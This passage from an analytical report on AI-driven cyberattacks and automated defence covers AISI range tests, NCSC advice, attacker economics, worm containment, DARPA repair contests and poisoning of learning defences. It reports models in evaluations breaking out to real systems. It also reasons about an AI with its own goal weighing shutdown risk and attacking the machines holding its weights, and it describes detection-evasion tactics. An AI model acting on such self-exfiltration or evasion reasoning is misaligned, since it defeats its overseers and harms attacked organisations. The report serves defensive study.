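|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
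| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% | 3% | under 0.01% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run on the undefended range. If defenders had a 5% chance of expelling them each hour, a median run of the faster model would be about four times as likely as the slower model's to finish before being expelled. Greater speed only saved money in AISI's test, but it could decide whether an attack on a real company succeeds. A 15-hour attack that began at six in the evening would end soon after nine the next morning, before many office staff had read the night's alerts.

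In practice, the chance of expulsion would vary, since some parts of an attack are easier to notice than others. An attacker could also move slowly and quietly, which lowers the hourly risk but makes the attack take longer.

Expelling an attacker helps much less if the attacker can return immediately. With a 3% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would need about 30 attempts on average. Even if each were of median length, the total would be only about $5,200 in model usage. Defenders therefore have to fix whatever let the attacker in before the attacker returns.

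### Tests with an active defender

A fuller test would run the same attacks twice, once on the network as it stands and once with a team defending it. Researchers could then compare how soon the defenders noticed an intrusion with how soon the attacker reached its goal. They would also need to let the attacker return after the defenders had changed passwords and isolated machines, because an attacker that can adapt to those changes is a much greater threat than one that can only follow a single route. They should also count how often the defenders cut off legitimate staff by mistake, because a team could stop any attacker by disconnecting every machine at the first alert, but the company could not operate that way.

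AISI has not published such a test of the Astra models. The NCSC thinks attacks like these would probably be detectable, but Zero Energy could not show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access on a live network.

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports the only result with an active defender. The company's automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during the attack, and the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. In several set-ups the defender stopped every attack. These figures come from a company promoting its own software, and its attackers were not the Astra models. It is still plausible that an active defender lowers the success rate, and the wide range suggests that its effectiveness depends heavily on the network.

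### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons, which measure how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counting only tasks that models completed with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

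AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. The February estimate also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. An attacker willing to spend $168 can therefore get considerably more out of a model than a test with the lower limit would show.

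The cyber ranges show a similar acceleration, though it can't be expressed as a doubling time. About seven months passed between the first success on The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, and the perfect record on Zero Energy. Zero Energy took five months to build, so AISI can hardly produce harder tests faster than models learn to pass them.

A second evaluator, Irregular, also found a jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token. These flaws were in real products, so the router mistake in Zero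 Energy cannot explain the difference between the two models.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber ability, one level above the "High" rating it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is close to the second description if a target can count as "hardened" without anybody defending it.

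AI models had become more capable, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Attackers may need time to adopt new tools, and some intrusions may go unnoticed for months.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

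Peter Haigh set out the government's response in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the day AISI published its results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It added that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

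Its recommendations are partly more hardening and partly faster response:

| Recommendation | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| Disconnect from the internet whatever does not need it | Hardening |
| Put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a private network | Hardening |
| Use passkeys, or a second login factor where passkeys are impossible | Hardening |
| Remove unsupported software and replace old systems that nobody can monitor or update | Hardening |
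| Install security updates within hours rather than days | Both |
| Monitor continuously for signs of a break-in | Response |
| Be able to isolate a system and recover it, and rehearse doing so | Response |
| Keep tested backups | Recovery |

Updates are both a fixed measure and a responsive one, because each update is a fixed repair, but installing updates quickly is a response to newly discovered flaws. Fast updating doesn't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and Irregular's results show that models can find such flaws. Disconnecting a system from the internet removes that route of attack whatever flaws the system has.

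The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Zero Energy already had several protections like those in the upper half of the table, and the models defeated them, with some help from the faulty router. It had no one to do the monitoring and isolation in the lower half. The test therefore gives companies a strong reason not to rely on hardening alone, but it does not measure how much protection they would gain by responding faster.

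## Whether the limits on human offenders would bind an AI attacker

Some of the obstacles that stopped burglars and slowed armed groups may hardly affect an AI attacker, depending largely on whose goal it serves. A criminal who uses AI as a tool still wants money or secrets and fears prison. An AI pursuing its own goal might want something else, and nobody could imprison it. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns criminals and spies who use AI.

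### Six obstacles compared

| Obstacle for people | For a criminal using AI | For an AI with its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar ground | Much weaker online | Much weaker online |
| Narrow skills | Weaker | Weaker |
| Effort | Becomes a computing bill | Becomes a need for computing power |
| Fear of capture | Persists | Becomes a risk of shutdown |
| Loss of members | Persists for people, not for software | Depends on who controls the copies |
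| Knowledge nobody can write down | Weaker, except in physical work | Weaker, except in physical work |

A burglar's knowledge of his own streets is of little use in another town, but knowledge of a piece of software is useful in any country, because the same software runs in all of them. AI agents can also explore an unfamiliar network quickly, as they did in the Zero Energy test. The best-known tool for exploring real organisations' networks in this way is Artex, a free program released in the summer of 2026 that lets a language model carry out most stages of a break-in. An FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes intruders who used Artex and went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

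The alert adds that people with minimal technical expertise can use Artex to attack several complex targets at once. A fraudster who has only ever tricked people over the phone could take up hacking without learning how. AI seems to help experienced hackers less. The NCSC thinks that such tools add speed and persistence but no new capability, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Novices can also go wrong. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reviews attack code posted online, and Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written examples are now common for the most publicised flaws. A beginner may not recognise a fake, though an agent that can run the code on a test machine would soon find that it does nothing.

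Setbacks do not discourage an AI agent the way they discouraged some burglars. But its effort takes computing that someone has to pay for, and that cost still rules out some targets.

Fear of capture deters a person who uses an AI to carry out an attack much as it did before. For an AI with its own goal, the nearest equivalent is the risk that its developer might notice the attack and then retrain it or shut it down. This risk would make the AI cautious only if it expected to be discovered and its goal depended on what happened afterwards. A model whose only goal was to finish its current task might have no reason to hold back.

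When the IRA lost a member, it also lost his knowledge, whereas an attacker who loses one copy of a program loses almost nothing if he has another. The developer of Artex withdrew it in October after criminals abused it, but Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition kept it available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal, although some belong to researchers and security testers.

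A model that runs only on its developer's computers would be easier to stop than a human gang, because the developer could shut down every copy within minutes, whereas police cannot count on arresting every member at once.

Practical know-how, which Kenney found so hard to pass on, is easier to copy from a model. The skills it gained in training are in its weights, and anyone who copies the file gets all of them. As for what an agent learns later, during attacks, Zhuo and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that hacking agents did not accumulate experience or improve their strategies over time. By November the NCSC was saying that newer tools learned instantly from their failures. Both can be true, because an agent may adjust its approach several times during one break-in and retain nothing for the next. A file of notes that every copy of the agent reads would carry lessons from one attack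 to the next, and spread them far faster than any armed group could. Public reports give little idea of how often attackers use such files.

### Small targets that become worth attacking

Attackers have long ignored many badly protected systems because breaking into them was not worth the work. Finding a flaw and building an attack takes about the same work whether ten organisations use the software or ten million. Zhuo and colleagues point to Equifax, an American credit bureau, where attackers needed months to exploit a flaw and extract the data. Few victims are worth that much skilled work to an attacker.

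If *n* organisations use a program, an attacker who tries them all can expect a profit of

*n*(*sv* − *c*) − *F*

where *s* is the chance that each attempt succeeds, *v* is what a success brings in, *c* is the cost of an attempt and *F* is the cost of developing the attack. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds, a success brings in $1,000 and an attempt costs $20. Each user of the program is then worth $80 to the attacker. If development costs $40,000, he needs 500 users to break even, so a program with 100 users is safe. If AI reduces the development cost to $800, he needs only ten, and the same program earns him $7,200.

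AI could also raise *v*. Ransomware gangs have mostly treated their victims alike because studying each one took too long. An agent can read a company's documents, images and recordings to find what the company would pay most to keep private. Attackers who get into a neglected system, such as a forgotten web service, can also sometimes move on to the better-protected network behind it.

This weakens one of the reasons fixed measures have worked. Dutch immobilisers deterred professional car thieves partly because the cars without them were too old to be worth much. If AI makes low-value targets profitable, an attacker who meets a hardened target has more alternatives.

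But an attacker with enough computing power can attack every profitable target at once. Displacement happens because a thief who cannot rob one house has time to rob another. An AI attacker that can attack both targets will attack the second whether or not the first is hardened, so hardening one does not shift the attack to the other, though total harm may be much greater. The pessimistic argument's conclusion that a fixed measure mostly shifts harm would then be less true of an AI attacker than of a human one, at least when the attack is for money and any victim will do.

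Some attempts also cost too much to be treated as almost free. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the attacker would need $1,680 from each successful break-in to cover the computing alone. Long, careful attacks would therefore still be profitable only against richer victims, while small victims would face quick, simple attacks. Someone would also have to collect and launder the ransom.

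Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may avoid tools that are expensive and prone to failure. They reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable but spread because they lowered costs. The rapid adoption of Artex in the autumn supports that reply, but the evidence for a shift to small targets is weaker. The known victims of Artex campaigns include South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. In another campaign, attackers compromised a cloud backup service, then tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. Small victims attract less attention, so more of them could be missing from the record.

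*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which run many small websites. That share is larger than in the past, but part of the increase comes from better records, because since 2024 security firms have been recording many more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, the most popular of these systems.

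### Obstacles that remain

A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts, but it cannot stop someone who runs a downloaded model. The NCSC links the autumn's attacks to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. Closing accounts therefore matters mainly for the newest models.

Attackers also need servers, internet addresses and some way to get paid. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current term for AI, lists addresses used in attacks. It warns that hosting companies often reassign these addresses, so one an attacker used last week may now belong to an innocent customer. Blocking the addresses delays attackers and costs them some money but seldom stops them.

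Each attempt also risks exposure. The FBI describes bursts of traffic, many rapid queries and new accounts created within seconds. Some attackers left the word "artex" in the label that their software sends to every website it contacts. A filter for this word is a weak fixed measure, since an attacker can defeat it by changing the label. The bursts are harder to hide unless the attacker slows down. The NCSC thinks that current tools are easy to detect, but that future ones designed for stealth may not be.

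Running many copies can even help the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of revealing the attacker's method, and everyone can block the method once one organisation has seen it. The attacker then gets about 1,000 attempts on average before discovery, whether he runs one copy or a thousand. More copies help him only because defenders take time to react. If they need a day to spread the warning, a thousand copies can keep attacking throughout that day. If each copy used a different method, discovering one method would not stop the other copies, and Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods considerably.

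The need for physical trials is a stronger limit. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, whose argument Martin reported in September, observes that success is clear in an attack on software, which either works or does not. An agent that gets a result every minute can make 1,440 attempts in a day. If a physical trial takes a week, one team can run 52 in a year. Each trial uses up materials, may leave evidence and can injure the people involved. The result may also be hard to interpret, as the IRA found with its failed bombs.

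Living things vary, so the same action can have different effects and an attacker learns less from a single trial. Computer simulation can replace some trials, but only for processes that scientists already understand well. An AI would also need people to do the manual work, and those it hired or deceived could make mistakes, lose their nerve or go to the police, so it would still face most of the obstacles that human attackers face.

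This contrast is inferred from the nature of the work rather than from tests of AI attackers. It depends more on the route of attack than on the target. An electronic lock or a factory's control system is a physical object, but an attacker who can reach its software still quickly learns whether an attempt worked.

### Attacks on real organisations in 2026

As of September, nobody had seen attacks rise in step with the record number of software fixes. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks it had seen used only familiar weaknesses, and it thought standard security practice could prevent nearly all of those attacks.

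That pattern suggests that AI mainly reduced the effort attacks require. An automated search can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or unprotected connection that could once go unnoticed for years. The size of the rise is uncertain because the NCSC published no count in its announcement and the FBI gave none in December. Artex is also easy to recognise, so victims may have identified AI-assisted attacks more often than before.

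Counts of software flaws give firmer numbers but measure something narrower. Three companies have compared the growth in all recorded flaws with the growth in those attackers are known to have used. Garrity reports VulnCheck's figures, Hinton (2026) reports those of Cisco's research group Talos in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, and Greig (2026) reports Google's in *Google*.

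| Company | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco Talos, one year to October 2026 | +105% | +37% |
| Google, January to August 2026 | +113% (August against January) | +67% (monthly average against 2025) |

Exploited flaws grew more slowly in every row. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts them at 1.4% of recorded flaws in the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year and the exploited share was still about 1.4%.

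The number of exploited flaws still rises if they remain a steady share of a fast-growing total. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 for the year by mid-November. If it counted both in the same way, attackers went from about 2.7 newly exploited flaws a day in the first half to about 6.4 a day after that. This increase coincided with the rise that the NCSC reported.

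The share is a poor measure of danger for other reasons too. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks these counts, does not calculate it because the number of recorded flaws has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations register them. The share also counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used against 10,000 companies. A forgotten password is not a recorded software flaw, so attacks of the kind the NCSC described could multiply without changing the share.

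Attackers may also need time to exploit a published flaw, since many flaws come under attack only months or years after publication. The median delay for newly exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but it would have fallen even without faster attackers, because recent flaws became a larger share of the total. The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication was about 200, much the same as in the two previous years.

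Record numbers of fixes may help attackers. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June. Anyone can compare a program before and after an update to see what it fixed, then attack organisations that have not installed it. Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI for this more than for finding unknown flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

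Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used only 14, or 1.3%. This is reassuring about flaws that researchers find and report, but it is little evidence about flaws that criminals find with AI, because criminals have good reason to keep those secret.

These counts are consistent with the view that searching for gaps has become easier. They cannot show how often an attacker who meets a well-defended company moves to another, because they include no data on the same attackers across targets. To measure that, investigators would have to track particular groups before and after their victims closed a gap.

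### An AI pursuing a goal of its own

According to ThreatRoundup, people still chose the targets and supervised the work in the attacks the FBI described in December. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Those goals limit what such groups do. Thieves stop when they no longer expect a profit, and the Tamil Tigers left some barriers alone, apparently because they feared a backlash abroad.

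An AI with its own goal might lack these reasons to stop, but it might also have less reason to switch targets. If it wanted to copy itself out of its developer's computers, it would have to attack the machines that held its weights, so hardening them could not divert the attack to another target. The outcome would depend on how many attempts the AI could make before someone noticed, and on whether the developer then shut it down.

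There is very little evidence about such an attacker. The nearest cases come from the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most got in using basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents show that a model can leave the area its testers intended. But the testers had given the models hacking tasks, and a model that leaves the intended area while carrying out its task may have no other goal.

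Researchers could get better evidence of an independent goal by giving a model ordinary work on a test network and varying whether breaking into another machine would help with that work. A model pursuing only its assigned task should break in only when doing so helps. The case for an independent goal would be much stronger if the model sought the same access whatever its task, did worse at the task to get it, or carried on after its operator had ended the work. In a real incident, investigators would look for the same behaviour in the logs, along with signs that no person had chosen the target.

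The same experiment could measure switching costs. Once a model had shown such a goal, researchers could close the route it was using and make the remaining routes steadily slower, more expensive or more likely to lead to discovery. The point at which the model gave up would be its switching cost, which researchers could compare with its switching cost for an assigned goal.

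## Automatic response that adapts without being an agent

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15 hours to break into Zero Energy, even with nobody defending it. But some attacks finish in minutes, before a security team could read the first alert. Software can respond that quickly, and the simplest software that does so has little in common with an AI agent.

### How a feedback loop works

A thermostat uses a sensor to measure a room's temperature and follows a rule, such as turning the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. The heating changes the temperature, which the sensor then measures again. This cycle is a feedback loop, and a defence that works this way is a closed-loop response. Insulation is more like static hardening because it stays the same all year, whereas the thermostat runs the heating for longer when the weather turns cold.

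A bank's fraud-scoring system is a feedback loop whose rule can change. For each card payment, a model estimates the probability of fraud from facts such as the amount, the shop and the time of day, and the bank declines the payment if the estimate is too high. Customers later report payments they did not make, and the bank retrains the model on those reports. If thieves switch from buying phones to buying gift cards, the scores for gift cards rise after the next retraining, even though nobody has written a rule about them.

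The thieves still have time until that retraining, and customers may take weeks to notice a fraud. The bank also does not automatically find out which declined payments were honest. It has to ask the customers or let through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline. Otherwise the model learns mostly from payments that it already scored as safe.

False alarms are also a problem even when the error rate is low. Suppose 500 of a bank's million daily payments are fraudulent, and the model stops 80% of them but also blocks one honest payment in 1,000. The bank then declines 400 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 honest ones.

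### Where a loop becomes an agent

A planning system updates its estimates, but it also predicts the results of different series of actions and picks the series with the best predicted outcome. If a bank told such a system to reduce fraud, the system might let a suspicious payment through to trace the money, then freeze several accounts at once, even though no one had written that procedure.

The three components of agency that Bengio and colleagues describe apply to these systems in different degrees:

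| | Thermostat | Retrained fraud score | Planning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Heating on or off | Approve or decline | Any tool its operator provides |
| Goal-directedness | A temperature setting | None, or a slight preference | Chooses actions for their results |
| Intelligence | Almost none | Narrow | Can be broad |

There is no agreed point at which a loop becomes an agent. A thermostat arguably has a goal, since it keeps the room near a chosen temperature, and is therefore a very weak agent. The fraud score is a harder case, because a bank has good reason to give one kind of error more weight than another, and Bengio and colleagues would count that weighting as a preference.

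The bank can keep the preference out of the model by having it estimate only the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. People then set a separate rule: decline the payment if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *L* is the loss from a fraud and *C* is the cost of refusing an honest customer. If *L* is $200 and *C* is $5, the bank declines payments with a fraud probability above 5/205, or about 2.4%. The whole system still favours some outcomes over others, but anyone at the bank can read the preference and change it.

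The model's training objective matters more than whether it is called an agent. A model trained to minimise next year's recorded losses is rewarded for what happens after its decisions, unlike one trained to predict which payments customers will report. If the loss-minimising model also controlled the form for reporting fraud, it could learn that a longer form leads to fewer reports, and so to lower recorded losses. Restricting it to approving or declining payments would prevent that.

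### Ten minutes in January 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90% of those that were vulnerable, within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. A defence that responded *t* seconds late therefore faced

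2^(*t*/8.5)

times as many infected machines. A delay of ten seconds gives a factor of 2.3, and a delay of one minute gives about 130. The estimate of the doubling time could be wrong by a second either way, which puts the one-minute factor anywhere between 80 and 256. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled only every 37 minutes, so a minute's delay would have meant about 2% more infected machines.

Slammer spread so fast because it fitted into a single small message and did not wait for a reply before sending the next. Its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, though the worm did not destroy data. Within an hour, many network administrators had blocked the port (a numbered channel for messages) that the worm used. This freed up their networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and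 colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast had to be automatic.

A fixed measure would also have worked. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier, and patched machines were safe however fast the worm spread.

### How fast and how widely to respond

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated automatic defences against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second out of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. At the start of the outbreak, it therefore found a new victim on average every

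2³² / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds

or about 20 minutes. If every network blocks each infected machine in less time than that, the average machine infects fewer than one other and the outbreak dies out. The simulations gave the same 20-minute limit.

Blocking the worm's code instead of the infected machines gave the defence two hours to respond, because one captured copy is enough to recognise all the others. Against a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second, it had only about two minutes. Slammer averaged 4,000 addresses a second early on but had fewer machines to infect. Given both differences, it was about as hard to contain as a worm with Code Red's 360,000 targets that tried 830 addresses a second, so the defence would have had roughly two minutes.

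These limits assume that every network takes part. When only the 100 largest internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm trying 100 addresses a second could still use the other 0.3% to infect 18% of the vulnerable machines within a day, even if the filters reacted in under a second. The 18% is a deliberately cautious figure, which only one in 20 simulated outbreaks exceeded. Filtering at the 100 largest providers worked much better than filtering at half of all customer networks (more than 5,000), because the large providers carry so much of other people's traffic.

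Some worms could spread too fast for any response. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a 2004 study that simulated a version of Slammer with a list of vulnerable machines prepared in advance. The simulated worm reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. A loop that takes a second to react would act too late, so the machines would need protection already in place.

### DARPA's contests in automatic repair

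Blocking a worm does not fix the flaw it exploits. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has held two contests for systems that find and repair flaws without human help.

More than 100 teams registered for the first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in August 2016. According to USENIX (2018), the organisers physically disconnected the computers from outside help and sent them programs to search for flaws and repair. The systems also had to attack their opponents' copies. Some programs contained famous old flaws, and Dark Reading reported that six of the seven systems patched the one Slammer had used and six patched Heartbleed. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won even though TechBeacon says it crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest.

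The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 and used real open-source software with flaws that the organisers had planted. Seven finalists' systems ran for 143 hours without human intervention. Each could use up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. A patch earned more points than proof that a flaw existed, and late answers earned less.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. That is too slow to stop Slammer but much faster than attackers were in 2026, when they were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days. However, a patch protects only the organisations that install it.

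DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. But a task could be a proof, a patch, a check of someone else's bug report or a set of linked findings, and several teams could succeed at the same one. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched. This is probably too high for a single system, since seven teams were repeating each other's work.

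The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25, 12 of which the systems had patched. In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found another 83, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Many of the patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues report these accuracy rates for the five highest-scoring teams:

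| Team | Final score | Accuracy of submitted patches |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% |

Automatic tests do not catch all such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI patching tools the planted flaws, along with an input that triggered each one. They then manually checked the patches that had passed every automatic test and found that 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover, or added a new bug. This is a weakness in the loop's sensor, because if the tests measure only whether the program still crashes, the loop will accept any change that stops the crash.

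Reliability mattered as much as skill. Trail of Bits' system became inactive after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept running and won easily. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

The contest also included systems on both sides of the blurred line between loop and agent. Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short, while Theori gave its language models as much autonomy as possible. The two finished with nearly equal scores, and Theori would have come second without its penalty for inaccurate submissions. Both systems stopped early, so their scores are not enough to determine which design is better, but they show that a system can do well at this work without much freedom to plan.

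### An attacker and a defender taking turns

In the contests, the flaws did not change in response to the repairs. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which an attacker tries again after each repair. One AI agent attacked a pharmacy management web application with ten known flaws and reported each successful attack. Another agent used the reports to change the code, restarted the application and checked that it still worked. The agents repeated this for up to five rounds. Neither model was retrained, so the improvements were in the repaired application rather than the agents.

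By the third round the defence succeeded in 80% of cases, and by the fifth in 90%. A case counted as a success if the attack failed and the application still worked. In some successful cases, therefore, the defender may not have repaired the flaw, and the attacking agent may simply have failed to exploit it.

The clearest benefit was fewer destructive repairs. Without the attacker's reports, a defending agent blocked the attack but broke the application in up to 60% of cases, for instance by deleting an essential file. With the reports, this never happened. The loop also processed 18% less text, since the defender did not have to search the whole program for each flaw.

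In another experiment, the attacker tried to get a language model to answer harmful requests, and the defender rewrote the rules of a filter that screened them. After four rounds, the filter stopped the attacker on 45% of the harmful requests, up from none. Successful attacks took 11 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 at the start. The filter blocked very few harmless requests, and the four rounds cost about $11 in total.

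The attacker could make up to 30 attempts at each request and still succeeded with 55% of the requests. The same filter stopped 99% of the requests in one published collection and all of those in another, but those requests were not adapted to the filter, and even the original filter had stopped 96% of the first collection. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between fixed and adapted attacks.

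Both sides in this study were agents, so it is not an example of adaptation without agency. But the filter it produced only classifies requests according to a list of rules. An organisation could use an agent to improve such a filter in a sealed test environment, have people check the new rules, and then run the filter without the agent.

### Misleading a defence that learns

A defence that learns from attacks relies on data that attackers control. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, studied a system that collected copies of a worm, found the pieces of data they all shared and blocked any message containing all of those pieces. Attackers can exploit this by adding pieces the worm does not need.

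The trick would also work on police looking for a gang. If every member wears a red hat and yellow gloves, the police may include both in the description. The gang then stops wearing the hats, and nobody matches the description. Once the police have corrected it, the gang stops wearing the gloves. Similarly, a worm with 400 unnecessary pieces of data can drop them one at a time and force 400 corrections.

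Newsome and colleagues simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines. They assumed, in the defence's favour, that it never mistook harmless data for the worm and could send its corrections everywhere instantly. The worm infected 0.5% of the machines without the trick and 33% with it before the defence learned to recognise it.

Attackers can also make an attack resemble legitimate traffic, so that the defence must either let the attack through or block honest users. Newsome and colleagues give the example of spam containing phrases from job offers. A filter that learns to block this spam may also block a real job offer, which could harm the recipient far more than reading some spam would.

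The learner's design matters. In one comparison, the system that Newsome and colleagues studied missed 70% of the worm's messages after 100 samples, while a newer system called Hamsa missed only 5%. Hamsa stops adding details to its description once the description rarely matches harmless traffic, so it picks up fewer useless details. But Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved limits on how quickly any learner of this type can find the right description when an adversary supplies the samples.

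Newsome and colleagues therefore suggest watching a vulnerable program as the attack takes control of it. The defence can then record which parts of the message the attack needs and ignore the rest. In the police example, this would mean looking for whoever is carrying the stolen goods, whatever he is wearing. They also suggest training on attack samples that did not come from the attacker, and using learning methods with a proven limit on how many mistakes they make.

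### Limiting the harm from mistakes

A loop that acts in seconds can also repeat a mistake everywhere in seconds. Blocking Slammer's port was safe because few people needed it for anything important. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) point out in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. An attacker who knew that a defence would block such a port automatically could trigger the block on purpose.

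One safeguard is to choose actions that do little harm when they are wrong. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal to limit how quickly each computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. Most legitimate users would hardly notice, but a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly. If that had lengthened Slammer's doubling time to 85 seconds, the number of infected machines would have grown 1.6-fold in the first minute instead of about 130-fold. The growth would still have been exponential, so the limit gives defenders more time to respond in another way but does not stop the worm.

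Reversible actions also reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops and its software cuts a laptop off from the network whenever it detects signs of an intrusion. If it wrongly isolates five laptops a day and a technician takes half an hour to check and reconnect each one, employees lose a total of two and a half hours of laptop use a day. If the software wiped the laptops instead, a mistake could destroy someone's work. Isolating a laptop that an intruder had compromised would raise *q*, the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, unless the intruder had already reached another machine.

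The company could also require a person's approval before the software isolates more than 50 laptops. An attacker who provoked false alarms could then cut off only 1% of the staff. But the cap would also restrict the response to a real attack. If a worm's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, 50 infected laptops would become 100 long before anyone approved isolating more. A better rule would set different limits for different actions, with a low cap on isolating servers that many people depend on and no cap on blocking a port that nobody uses.

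### New variants and missing sensors

Feedback loops adapt best to new versions of an attack that they can already detect. A retrained fraud score can flag thieves who switch from buying phones to buying gift cards, because both purchases appear in the payment records. A worm filter based on what the attack must do to succeed can recognise copies that look different. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents that choose each step as they go to be harder to recognise than worms, because their attacks may share no signature.

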